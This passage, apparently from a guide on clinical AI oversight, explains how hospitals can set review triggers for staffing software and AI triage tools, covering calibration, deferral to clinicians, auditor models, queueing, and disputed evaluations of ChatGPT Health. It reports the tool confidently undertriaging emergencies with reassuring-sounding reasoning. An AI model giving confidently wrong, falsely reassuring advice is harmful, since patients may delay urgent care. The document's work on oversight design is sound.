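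That is impressive for so little data, but the model tended to underestimate need on the wards with the highest workload, where errors are most likely to delay help. The researchers also removed two wards from the data because more than a third of the predictions there fell outside the usual limits. One was a surgical high care unit, where the estimates were generally too low. The published error therefore covers only the remaining wards, in the hospital where the model was trained.

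Suppose the invented medical ward now has 24 patients and needs 40 registered nurse hours. One of the four nurses goes home an hour early, which leaves 31 hours. That is nine hours short, which should trigger NICE's flag. But the software underestimates the need by about 13%, at 34.9 hours, so the shortfall appears to be 3.9 hours and doesn't trigger the flag.

A much smaller error would have the same effect. With 31 hours available, the flag isn't raised if the estimate is 39 hours or less, and 39 is only 2.5% below the true need, which is about half the model's average error. The check on patients per nurse isn't triggered either, because the three nurses who aren't in charge have exactly eight patients each.

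If the software uses the same estimate to recommend staffing and to decide whether the recommendation is adequate, the trigger mainly checks the software's arithmetic. Triggers should therefore not rely only on that estimate, and the hospital needs at least one that would still fire if the estimate were badly wrong.

NICE's rule that a ward must never have fewer than two registered nurses can catch a shortage that the flag on hours misses. A small ward might require ten registered nurse hours on an eight-hour night but have only one registered nurse, who provides eight. That 20% shortfall is too small to set off the flag on hours. Yet if she is with a dying patient behind a closed door, no registered nurse is watching the other patients.

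The judgement of the nurse in charge is another independent check. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) measured staffing in 941 American hospitals by asking nurses whether their workload was safe. In for-profit hospitals, 71% said it wasn't, compared with 54% in nonprofit ones. Surgical patients in for-profit hospitals had a 30-day death rate 0.48 percentage points higher, and the staffing measure statistically accounted for 45% of that difference. These results are a good reason to ask the nurse in charge whether staffing is safe, but they are hospital averages from one point in time, so they can't prove cause or show how well one nurse's answer predicts harm on one shift.

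How the hospital words its question to nurses will affect the number of reviews. In Griffiths and colleagues' study, nurses judged staffing insufficient for good care on about 22% of shifts (76% on one unit) but reported necessary care left undone on only 5%. A trigger based on whether staffing was sufficient would send more than one shift in five to a manager, so a hospital might use the question about undone care as the trigger and keep the answers about sufficiency for its regular staffing reviews.

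The software's own output can also help identify wards where its estimates deserve less trust. Meredith and colleagues suggest that users of their model might consider adjusting estimates above 1.75 posts per patient and estimates for wards with high-care beds. A hospital could set a trigger that sends these estimates to a senior nurse before the software uses them.

### Forecast triggers, live triggers and margins

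A hospital can apply a trigger to a roster weeks ahead or to a ward during the shift. A forecast trigger leaves time to find cover or postpone an operation, but it relies on predictions about patients. A live trigger is based on the patients and nurses actually present, but by then the manager may have few options other than moving a nurse from another ward or delaying an admission.

The forecast trigger needs to allow for the wider range of possible outcomes. Say the software predicts that a shift in three weeks will require 40 hours and rosters 36, a shortfall of four hours. If past forecasts have often been six hours too low, the shift might require 46 hours and end up ten short. The hospital could apply the 8-hour limit to 46 instead of 40, which would send any roster below 38 hours to a manager. It could also flag any forecast well below the actual need on the same weekday in recent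 weeks. This second check doesn't depend on the forecasting model being right, though it will cause needless reviews around public holidays.

Live triggers need real-time data, which many hospitals lack. NICE wants the nurse in charge to compare staff with patients' needs on every shift, or at least once every 24 hours, and to watch for red flags throughout. Only one of the six organisations that Allen and colleagues studied had real-time workload data for daily decisions. In another, a senior nurse on call started walking round the wards with pen and paper at seven and finished at best by half past nine, so a trigger calculated from her notes would already be out of date for the first ward.

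Where data arrive every hour, small changes can switch a trigger on and off. The following invented readings show one ward's shortfall for the shift, with an 8-hour limit.

| | 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours short | 7.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| One limit: on above 8 | off | on | off | on | off | off |
| With a margin: on above 8, off below 6 | off | on | on | on | on | off |

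With a single limit, the manager gets two alerts about one problem, which seems to have gone away in between. Adding the margin gives her one alert that stays on until the ward has clearly improved. The margin should apply only to switching the trigger off. If the hospital also raised the limit for switching it on, patients would wait longer for help.

### Skill mix

Nursing assistants can't make up for missing registered nurses, so a trigger should count the two groups separately. Suppose a shift requires 40 registered nurse hours and 24 assistant hours, and the software recommends 28 and 36. Both total 64 hours, so a trigger based on total hours wouldn't fire, even though the ward is 12 registered nurse hours short and NICE's flag should fire. Ball and Griffiths report that death rates in the English trust were higher both when assistant staffing was low and when it was high. They read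 this as a warning against using assistants to cover for registered nurses.

Two registered nurses may also differ greatly in what they can do. To catch a case like the surgical ward's two temporary nurses, a hospital could require each shift to include at least one nurse who has worked on that ward for three months, and someone trained in each kind of specialist care the patients need. It could also limit the share of hours worked by temporary staff. NICE asks hospitals to record this share and judge it against a locally agreed level.

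In the hospital that Meredith and colleagues studied, the Safer Nursing Care Tool gave the total workload but not how many registered nurses, assistants or specialists were needed to meet it. A hospital that bases triggers on the tool has to add its own rules on skill mix.

### How people can game the numbers

When patient scores determine staffing, a ward that wants more nurses has a reason to score its patients too high. Meredith and colleagues found that 59% of patient scores on general and high-care wards were at level 1b, and they suspected that some of those patients belonged at level 0. The share could also be high because dependent patients often stay longer and so get scored more times.

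The pressure can also work the other way. A divisional nurse told Allen and colleagues that when a ward called its staffing unsafe and asked for another nurse, she would reply that she had none, so they would close the unit. She said this made people think again about how unsafe it really was. A ward that gets this answer a few times may stop asking, and its record will then look better.

Managers can also make available hours look higher than they are by counting people who should be doing something else. Allen and colleagues found that ward managers often took on patients themselves, and that hospitals used student nurses who were supposed to be extra to normal staffing. Moving a nurse to another ward can clear the trigger there but leave the nurse's original ward short without anyone noticing. A simple precaution is to recalculate the triggers for both wards before approving the move.

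The least visible way to avoid a staffing trigger is to change the number that actual staffing is compared with. If budget cuts reduce a ward's plan from six nurses to five and all five turn up, the ward has 100% of its planned staff, even if the patients need six. NICE therefore asks hospitals to record planned, required and available hours separately. A trigger should use the required hours, and the hospital should log who changes a threshold and why. Somebody from outside the ward should also rescore a sample of patients. Three of the six organisations in Allen and colleagues' study used outside checkers for their workload data.

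### HCA's Timpani

The staffing software most argued about in public in 2026 is HCA's Timpani. Justice writes in *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* that it takes account of staff skills and individual preferences and is used in nearly 80 hospitals. The article is on the website of the American Medical Association, whose programme for health systems includes HCA. By November 2026, HCA was giving a figure of more than 130 hospitals, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026).

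Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules* covers an early stage of the scheduling platform that HCA developed with the data company Palantir. HCA said that the software generated a schedule, which a manager then reviewed, and that the time needed to create schedules had fallen from between 10 and 20 hours a month to one.

This would save a lot of time, but it also limits what the review can achieve. If, for example, 40 nurses each work 13 shifts in a month, the schedule contains 520 assignments, and a manager who reviews it in an hour has about seven seconds for each. The manager needs triggers that flag the doubtful ones.

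Nurses' complaints became widely public in the autumn of 2026. In October, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported complaints about ignored shift preferences and concerns about staffing at several locations. In November, the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a study of several hospital technologies including Timpani. El Financiero reports that nurses in the study described six shifts in a row, ignored requests for days off and, in one case, a severely understaffed shift in intensive care.

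Wells and Park open with the best-known complaint about override. Susan, a nurse, has to work a shift she had asked not to work because all week she can't find anyone able to override the scheduling system. They say that Susan is fictional and that her day combines the experiences of real nurses. Her story may well reflect a common frustration, but it isn't evidence that nobody could change the schedule at a particular hospital. It is also consistent with HCA's account, because a manager could review a schedule before it takes effect and still be impossible to find when a nurse needs a change.

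The study draws on eight discussion groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60. All belonged to National Nurses United, a union critical of how hospitals use AI. According to El Financiero, Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are. HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effects. The objection is fair for claims about how often problems occur, but even one understaffed intensive care shift would deserve an investigation.

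In December, nurses protested in Tampa. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports a union survey of 256 Timpani users, which the union presented as evidence that the software made understaffed shifts and a poor mix of skills more likely. It also quotes Amanda Hollingshead, a nurse in an HCA emergency department in Florida, who said that the department now started the day with fewer staff and that Timpani created partial shifts for agency nurses when they weren't needed, which left gaps at busy times. Palantir didn't comment on the protest but had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said that its software helps hospitals run better and prevents deaths.

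The protest came as the union was starting contract talks at 18 HCA facilities, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026), so each side had reasons to describe the software in ways that helped its own case. The survey is evidence of what those nurses experienced and believed, and the time savings are HCA's own figures. To find out whether Timpani reduced staffing, an independent researcher would need the required, planned and available hours for each shift, before and after its introduction, in hospitals with and without it.

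A hypothetical example illustrates Hollingshead's complaint. An emergency department needs three nurses for the first four hours of a day and six for the next eight, a total of 60 nurse-hours. If the software schedules five nurses for all twelve hours, the total is also 60, but the department has two nurses too many for the first four hours and one too few for the next eight. Only a trigger that checks each hour, or each part of the day, would catch this.

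A hospital with similar software could respond to these complaints with the following rules, whose thresholds are illustrative.

| Complaint | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Six shifts in a row | Send any roster with more than four consecutive shifts to a manager |
| Ignored requests for days off | Send a nurse's second refused request in a month to a manager |
| Gaps at busy times | Send any schedule with less than 90% of the required nurses in any hour to a manager |
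| Too few nurses in intensive care | Alert the duty manager whenever the unit falls below its minimum |
| Nobody able to change the schedule | Name a person on every shift who can change it, and set a time limit for an answer |

The person with authority to change the schedule should preferably not be looking after patients on the short-staffed ward, because each review would take more nursing time away from it.

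## Setting triggers for triage recommendations

A triage trigger usually fires when the probability of an error passes a threshold. In the earlier example, the department reviews any recommendation of level 3 or below if the software gives at least a 20% probability that the patient belongs at level 1 or 2. This threshold makes sense only if one in five patients given a 20% probability does belong at level 1 or 2, and if a review becomes worth a nurse's time at that risk.

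### Scores, probabilities and uncertainty

A risk score ranks patients. The man with the cough scored 6 on NEWS2, so he is a greater worry than a patient who scored 3, but he isn't necessarily twice as likely to deteriorate. A hospital can check a probability by counting outcomes. If the software gives 100 patients a 34% probability of needing level 1 or 2, about 34 of them should need it. Software is *calibrated* when this holds across the whole range of probabilities.

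Calibration and good ranking are separate qualities. Halving every probability would make every number wrong but keep the patients in the same order. Software that gave every patient the department's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help in choosing whom to review.

The probability is less certain when it is based on fewer similar patients. If the 34% comes from 5,000 similar patients, the true figure is probably between 33% and 35%. If it comes from 50, anything from 22% to 48% is plausible. This uncertainty matters most when the stated risk is low. If none of 50 similar patients turned out to be urgent, the software might report a risk near zero, although a true risk of 6% would still fit the data. A department should send such a recommendation to a reviewer as out of range instead of trusting the low number.

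### Checking calibration

To check calibration, a hospital groups past recommendations by stated probability and counts how many patients in each group needed a more urgent level. The following invented figures cover 10,000 recommendations of level 3.

| Stated probability of undertriage | Patients | Average stated | Undertriaged | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 6,000 | 0.5% | 66 | 1.1% |
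| 1–5% | 2,400 | 2.5% | 84 | 3.5% |
| 5–20% | 1,200 | 10% | 132 | 11% |
| Above 20% | 400 | 35% | 118 | 29.5% |

The *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between stated and actual rates weighted by the number of patients, is only 0.9 percentage points. But in the lowest group the actual risk is more than twice the stated one, and with a threshold of 1% nobody would review those 6,000 patients, 66 of whom needed faster care. A hospital should therefore check calibration close to its threshold as well as on average. This requires many cases, because among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 0.6%, chance alone could easily produce anything from two to eleven undertriaged patients.

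*Platt scaling* is a simple correction that can remove errors that follow a regular pattern. It converts each stated probability c into log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), multiplies by A, adds B, and converts the result back into a probability. A computer finds the A and B that best fit past cases. For the table, A = 0.78 and B = −0.39 change 0.5% to 1.1%, 10% to 10.9% and 35% to 29.5%, which are close to the actual rates. The hospital should fit A and B on one group of patients and test them on another.

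Someone also has to decide which past patients were undertriaged. Wong's *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, which retrospectively tested language models on 236 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department, used two methods. In the first, two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience relabelled the cases from the information available at triage, and a third settled disagreements. The second compared the triage levels of 226 patients with how ill they later turned out to be. The two methods can give different answers for a patient who looked well on arrival and collapsed the next day, so a hospital should state which method its probabilities of undertriage are based on.

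### Why a language model's stated confidence needs the same check

In Yamin and colleagues' study, most language models' stated probabilities failed this kind of check. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt. A hospital that changes the prompt or the model version should therefore repeat the check.

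A single confidence figure doesn't show the direction of a possible error. If a model is 90% confident in level 3, the remaining 10% could belong to level 2, which would mean undertriage, or to level 4, which would mean overtriage. It is better to get a probability for each of the five levels and add up those for levels more urgent than the one recommended.

Platt scaling also works on stated confidence. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a language model that read descriptions of lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan, and stated how likely each was to be cancer. The model was overconfident, and Platt scaling cut its expected calibration error from 8.5 to 4.2 percentage points.

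### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose the software recommends a low-urgency level. Let p be the probability that this is undertriage (a miss), M the average harm from a miss, s the share of misses that a reviewer corrects, and R the burden of a review. M and R can be measured in any shared unit, such as money or minutes, because only their ratio matters.

Without a review, the expected cost is pM. With a review, the hospital pays R, and the reviewer still fails to correct some misses, so the expected cost is R + p(1 − s)M. The review is worthwhile when

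R + p(1 − s)M < pM, which simplifies to p > R/(sM).

The next table applies this to three complaints, with illustrative costs.

| Complaint, and what a miss would be | Cost of a miss | Threshold if s = 0.8 | Threshold if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprained ankle that is really a fracture | 5 reviews | 25% | 40% |
| Cough that is really pneumonia | 20 reviews | 6.3% | 10% |
| Indigestion that is really a heart attack | 200 reviews | 0.6% | 1% |

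One confidence cutoff for all three would be wrong. If the department reviewed every case with a risk above 5%, a patient with indigestion and a 3% risk would get no review, even though at s = 0.8 a review would prevent an expected loss equal to 4.8 reviews. The department would instead review a patient with an ankle injury and a 10% risk, which would prevent an expected loss equal to only 0.4 of a review.

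The formula can also be used to work out what an existing threshold implies about the harm of a miss. With s = 0.8, the 20% threshold for the man with the cough is right only if a miss is about as bad as losing the time taken by six reviews. At three minutes each, that is about 19 minutes of a nurse's time, which seems far too little for a missed serious infection in a man of 71. The trigger sent him for review because his probability was 34%, but it would not have done so for a similar patient at 15%.

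If a miss is weighted as heavily as 2,000 reviews, the threshold falls to 0.06%. No department has enough cases to check calibration at that level, so each has good reason to make review of such complaints mandatory, whatever the predicted probability. Low thresholds also produce many reviews, and a department short of reviewers may have to raise some thresholds.

Any threshold implies a weight for the harm of a missed heart attack, however uncomfortable it is to assign one. Researchers have started to compare triage methods using similar weights. Wong reports a weighted harm index of 13.7 per 100 patients for a language model that looked up guidelines and past cases, 19.5 for the nurses who originally triaged the patients, and 20.3 for the same model without these sources. Without the sources, the model undertriaged only four of the 236 patients but overtriaged 68, so its rank depends heavily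 on how much weight overtriage is given.

### When the reviewer changes a correct recommendation

Reviewers can also make good recommendations worse. Let h be the share of correct recommendations that a reviewer wrongly changes, and H the average cost of such a change. The expected cost of a review then increases by (1 − p)hH, and the rule becomes

p > (R + hH)/(sM + hH).

Suppose reviewers needlessly raise the urgency of one in 20 correct recommendations, and each time this puts a patient in a monitored bay, which costs as much as ten reviews. The review threshold then rises from 0.6% to 0.9% for indigestion and from 25% to 33% for an ankle injury.

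Wrongly lowering the urgency is much more harmful. If reviewers do this to one correctly triaged indigestion case in 100, and each such mistake does as much harm as a missed heart attack, the threshold rises to 1.9%, three times the original figure. A department could avoid this by letting reviewers of triggered low-urgency recommendations raise the level but not lower it. This would work for safety triggers, but reviewers would lose the chance to correct overtriage.

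### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea behind the formula goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that read printed characters. Chow worked out that such a machine should refuse to name a character when its probability of error is greater than the loss from refusing divided by the loss from an error. This *reject rule* is the formula above with s = 1, which assumes that whoever takes over always gets the answer right.

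Research on *selective prediction* examines how moving the threshold affects *coverage*, the share of cases the software decides itself, and accuracy on those cases. Accuracy usually rises as coverage falls. Islam and colleagues report that Certain-Net, an image model for lung nodules by some of the same researchers as ConfTriage, was 85.1% accurate across all cases and 95.6% accurate on the 55% with the highest certainty.

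ConfTriage runs a language model before Certain-Net. The language model classifies a nodule itself if the calibrated probability of cancer is at most 22% or at least 78%, and passes the rest to Certain-Net. In a retrospective test on 955 nodules, it passed on 23.5%, and the combination was right in 86.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% for the language model alone. Without calibration, it would have passed on about 35%.

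These are imaging results, and the uncertain cases went to another model instead of a person. The researchers also excluded nodules that radiologists had rated as ambiguous, which most need a second opinion. The two cutoffs are equally far from 50%, so they give equal weight to a missed cancer and a false alarm. A rule that counted a missed cancer as much worse would send a nodule with a 15% probability of cancer to a reviewer.

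Islam and colleagues also prove that their method loses little accuracy if each case's stated probability is close to its true one. They then treat a low calibration error as a sign that the two are close, but this doesn't follow. Software that gives every patient the average risk has no calibration error, yet that average may be far from the true risk for almost every patient.

*Learning to defer* also accounts for whether the human would do better on this particular case, so s in the formula varies from patient to patient. Suppose two patients each have a 10% risk of undertriage, and a miss is a loss equal to 50 reviews. One may be newly confused, which a senior nurse would notice eight times in ten, so her review prevents an expected loss equal to four reviews. The other may have a rare disease with normal vital signs, which she would spot one time in ten. Reviewing that patient prevents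 an expected loss equal to only half a review, and the department would do better to order a blood test.

CoDoC, a well-known early medical system of this kind, was published in 2023 by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google Research and partner institutions. It used past cases to find the range of a model's scores in which clinicians did better than the model, and sent new cases in that range to a clinician. On stored breast-screening images, it reduced false alarms without missing more cancers. It needed only the model's score, the clinician's past decision and the true diagnosis, so a hospital could in principle add it to a commercial product without access to the product's internal workings.

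Later designs also choose which human gets the case. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) describes a router for glaucoma images that chooses among 12 experts. It gives a missed glaucoma a higher penalty than a false alarm, adds a penalty for each expert's time, and defers when the expert's expected total is lower than the software's. Zhan reports a lower clinical penalty than with the software alone across three sets of stored eye images, though one set contained no expert decisions. If no expert is available, the router keeps the software's answer. That would be a poor fail-safe in triage, where a patient can wait at the more cautious level instead.

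### A test on real clinicians' readings

Most research on learning to defer has used simulated human decisions. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used readings by real radiologists. The dataset has 324 chest X-rays, read by up to ten radiologists with and without help from software, and the test covered 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the researchers pooled their answers to represent one imaginary average reader.

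The software alone was right in 92.0% of judgements, radiologists alone in 91.9%, and radiologists with software help in 92.3%. The classic method, which chooses between the software and an unaided human, reached 92.0%, the same as the software alone. When the researchers added the option of sending a case to a radiologist with the software's suggestion, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases sent to a human.

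That is a large improvement, but the router did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding. It had apparently learned which type of reader was best at each finding and was not using the individual X-ray. A hospital could get the same effect from a short written table. In triage, such a table might send all abdominal pain to a senior nurse and leave ankle injuries to the software, if the hospital's own records showed that this division worked.

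The researchers repeated the test on two larger sets of X-rays, where both versions beat the software and the humans. But they simulated both the software's predictions and the software-assisted readings, so these results are weaker evidence. All three tests were retrospective and used imaging data. A radiologist and a model can look at the same picture, but a triage nurse can get information the model doesn't have by asking the patient another question.

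### Auditor models in emergency care

A hospital can also train a second model, called an *auditor model*, to predict when the first is likely to be wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on past emergency visits to hospitals in Nashville and Boston. At triage, the main model predicted whether a patient would die or enter intensive care within 24 hours. At discharge, it predicted whether the patient would return within 30 days. If the auditor flagged a prediction as likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, the system would hide it from the clinician.

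The study used the clinicians' actual decisions but simulated their reactions to the predictions. A simulated clinician always followed the software's warning if the patient was elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and otherwise followed it 20% of the time. Simulated clinicians only ever raised the level of care.

The table shows the chance that each method would rank a patient who had the bad outcome above one who didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

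| Task | Software alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Best of three auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

The software was better than the clinicians at triage, and hiding some of its predictions there lost useful warnings. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, hiding predictions prevented most of the damage from bad advice. The Boston clinicians still did best with no software. The simulated clinicians followed every warning about a large group of patients, which probably made the bad advice at discharge look more harmful than it would be in practice.

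An auditor can do serious harm when the software is very accurate. The researchers also built an artificial model that was right 95% of the time. Showing all its predictions at triage in Nashville gave a result of 0.941. Adding one of the auditors lowered this to 0.772, the same as for clinicians alone, so that auditor must have hidden nearly all the useful predictions.

A review trigger could use an auditor to send doubtful predictions to a senior nurse instead of hiding them. Brown and colleagues didn't test this, and real clinicians may react differently to missing predictions. They also trained the auditors on the main model's predictions for patients in its training data. A model usually makes fewer mistakes on those patients, so a hospital should train its auditor on later ones. Quick treatment may also have kept some patients out of intensive care, which would make a correct urgent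 level look like a mistake in the records.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which the proposal for brain scans used, gives a set of possible labels instead of one. For triage, a hospital could take 999 past patients whose correct levels are known and note the probability that the software gave to each patient's correct level. To get sets that contain the correct level 95% of the time, the hospital ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 950th. If this is 12%, the set for each new patient contains every level with a probability of at least 12%.

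The software might give the man with the cough these probabilities:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3% | 31% | 58% | 7% | 1% |

His set is levels 2 and 3. A sensible trigger would send a recommendation to a reviewer whenever the set contains a more urgent level than the one recommended, so his case goes to the senior nurse. If the set contained only levels 3 and 4, the software's prediction would be uncertain, but recommending level 3 would pose little danger.

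The method guarantees that, on average, at least 95% of sets contain the correct level, even if the software's probabilities are badly calibrated. But the guarantee doesn't hold for each kind of patient separately. Among 1,000 patients, about 50 sets could omit the correct level. If only ten of those patients belong at level 1, all ten of their sets could be among the 50.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to the patients who skip review, those whose set contains a single triage level. If 400 of the 1,000 patients skip review and all 50 errors fall among them, 12.5% of their recommendations are wrong.

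A hospital can calibrate each level separately, but rare levels have few cases. For a 95% guarantee, it needs at least 19 past patients who belonged at level 1 before the method can leave level 1 out of any set. With fewer, every set contains level 1, and every recommendation of a less urgent level goes to a reviewer. The same problem affects small groups such as pregnant patients or people with sickle cell disease.

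The guarantee also assumes that new patients resemble the past ones. It may fail if the hospital calibrated in summer and a flu epidemic arrives, if a nearby emergency department closes, or if nurses start using a new form. Because people assign the "correct" levels, any mistakes they make carry over to the sets.

### Boundary cases in the Nature Medicine study

Even experts can't name a single correct triage level for some patients, and Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, published in *Nature Medicine*, included many such patients. The main test used 30 scenarios, each written with and without objective findings such as vital signs and test results. The researchers ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, reassurance from others and obstacles to getting care, which produced 960 responses. The tool had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor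 within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

Half of the scenarios had two acceptable answers. In the 12 where those were seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department, the tool gave one of these answers in 99.5% of responses. This mainly means that the tool almost never suggested waiting for weeks, and it doesn't show whether the tool picked the safer answer when that mattered.

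In one of these scenarios, a 45-year-old's left arm went numb twice in a week, for about 15 minutes each time. This may be a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain that can come before a stroke. The study's supplement, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, cites a stroke risk of about 4% in the first 24 hours. It accepts a clinic visit if a specialist can see the patient within a day, and otherwise favours the emergency department. However, the answer it counts as correct allows up to 48 hours, which is longer than the cited guideline allows.

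A better trigger than a confidence threshold would send every suspected transient ischaemic attack to someone who can check whether the clinic has an appointment within 24 hours, with the emergency department as the safe default. The threshold is the wrong tool for this patient because the missing fact is the clinic's availability.

### Confident undertriage

The asthma and diabetes cases behind the 52% undertriage rate show how a wrong recommendation can sound well reasoned. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and had low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, which the researchers treat as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health undertriaged the case in 13 of 16 responses, for example by advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the examples Ramaswamy and colleagues print, it pointed out that the patient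 could still speak in full sentences.

For the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, some responses named the condition and still advised waiting a day or two. The tool undertriaged the patient in five of 16 responses when the case included test results and in none when it didn't. The results may have seemed reassuring because several were normal. These are 16 variants of one case, so the difference may not hold for other patients, but it is a reason not to assume that more data always makes a recommendation safer.

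Nobody can tell from the published tables whether a confidence trigger would have caught these errors. The prompt asked the tool for its confidence from 0 to 100%, but the tables don't report the answers. A fixed rule would have caught the asthma case whenever the test results were available. The patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast someone can breathe out, was 62% of their personal best, so a rule that sends anyone with asthma below 75% to a nurse would have fired every time. (The 75% is illustrative.)

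The undertriaged responses printed in the study all gave the second most urgent answer, so a trigger that covered only the two least urgent answers would have missed them. When patients could safely stay at home and the case included no test results, the tool recommended more care than necessary in 95% of responses. In the peer review file published with Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, a reviewer thought that this tendency towards the middle levels probably came from the training data. Whatever the cause, a department that uses such a tool should calibrate each recommended level separately.

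### The dispute over the method

OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect how people use the tool. According to DHInsights, a digital health publication, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add details in response to questions. The researchers replied that their cases were clear and complete, and that the tool was unlikely to do better with the patchy descriptions real patients give. Both arguments are plausible, because a patient may leave out an important symptom, but a good follow-up question may bring it out.

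Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt's format. The original prompt demanded one of four letters, banned clarifying questions and told the tool to use only the information in the message. Their first experiment used an asthma case that language models had drafted under a physician's direction. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

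Their second experiment, which used the original study's cases and six models, suggested the opposite. The right-hand column covers the four versions of the asthma and diabetes emergencies.

| Format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Undertriage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

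Free answers had the highest undertriage rate here, but all the undertriaged ones recommended same-day care. The study scored this as "24 to 48 hours" because its scale had no level between that and going to the emergency department now. The reference answers are also open to dispute. When a clinician reviewed 15 difficult responses, the level they thought appropriate fell within the study's accepted range for only six.

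These experiments show that the measured undertriage rate depends heavily on the format of the answer. They don't rule out undertriage by ChatGPT Health, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access it and tested other models instead. ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of the same four cases in the original data, counting only the versions without variations in patient and circumstances.

A hospital can't take a threshold from either study. It has to measure undertriage with the exact model, prompt and answer format that its staff will use, and measure again when any of them changes. It also needs a rule for conditional advice. In the second experiment, 60% of the free answers made the urgency depend on something the patient should check or report, such as whether breathing was getting worse. Software that reduces such an answer to a single urgency level discards the condition. A trigger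 could instead send the answer to a nurse, who can check the patient's breathing within a minute.

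## Matching reviews to reviewers' time

To turn a trigger rate into staff time, a hospital needs to know how many recommendations arrive and how long a review takes. Suppose an emergency department's software makes 10 triage recommendations an hour, a review takes 6 minutes on average, and one senior nurse does nothing but reviews. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the later examples.) At a trigger rate of 15%, she gets 1.5 cases an hour and spends 9 minutes on them. Her *utilisation*, the share of her available time that reviews take up, is 15%. In general,

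utilisation = recommendations per hour × trigger rate × minutes per review ÷ (60 × number of reviewers).

In this department, utilisation happens to equal the trigger rate, because reviewing all 10 recommendations would take exactly an hour. At a trigger rate of 90%, the average case would wait almost an hour for the nurse, even though she would have six minutes an hour to spare. A manager who looked only at her spare time might conclude that one reviewer is enough.

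Cover is expensive even when there is little to review. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about 5.5 full-time posts of 37.5 hours, including the 22% allowance for absence used in the Safer Nursing Care Tool.

### How long a case waits

The simplest queue model assumes that cases arrive at random, that most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. Let S be the average review time, λ the number of cases arriving per minute, and W the average wait before a review starts. Utilisation is ρ = λS.

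A new case waits for all the cases ahead of it. If there are L of them on average, including the one under review, then W = LS. (The case under review counts in full because, with this pattern of review times, the time already spent on it tells nothing about the time left.) A general result called Little's law says that the average number of cases present equals the arrival rate times the average time each one stays, so L = λ(W + S). Combining the two gives

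W = λS(W + S) = ρ(W + S), and so W = ρS/(1 − ρ).

In the same model, the share of cases that wait longer than t minutes is ρ × e^(−(1 − ρ)t/S).

| Trigger rate | Reviews per hour | Average wait | Wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | 1 minute | 4% |
| 60% | 6 | 9 minutes | 31% |
| 90% | 9 | 54 minutes | 76% |

The wait rises steeply because the reviewer needs spare time to catch up after several cases arrive together, and 1 − ρ is the share of her time that is spare. When ρ is 100%, she never catches up. The 54 minutes is a long-run average, and a queue that starts each day empty takes many hours to build up to it. Variation in review times also lengthens the wait. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, all three average waits would be half as long. Passing the few very long cases to somebody else can therefore shorten the average wait by more than the review time it saves.

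### Peaks and interruptions

Queues in real departments are worse than in the model because patients come in waves. Suppose the trigger rate is 60% and arrivals double to 20 an hour between 18:00 and 21:00. The nurse gets 12 cases an hour but can finish only 10. By 21:00 the queue is about six cases longer than at 18:00, which adds 36 minutes to the wait. When arrivals return to normal, she needs an hour and a half to clear the extra cases.

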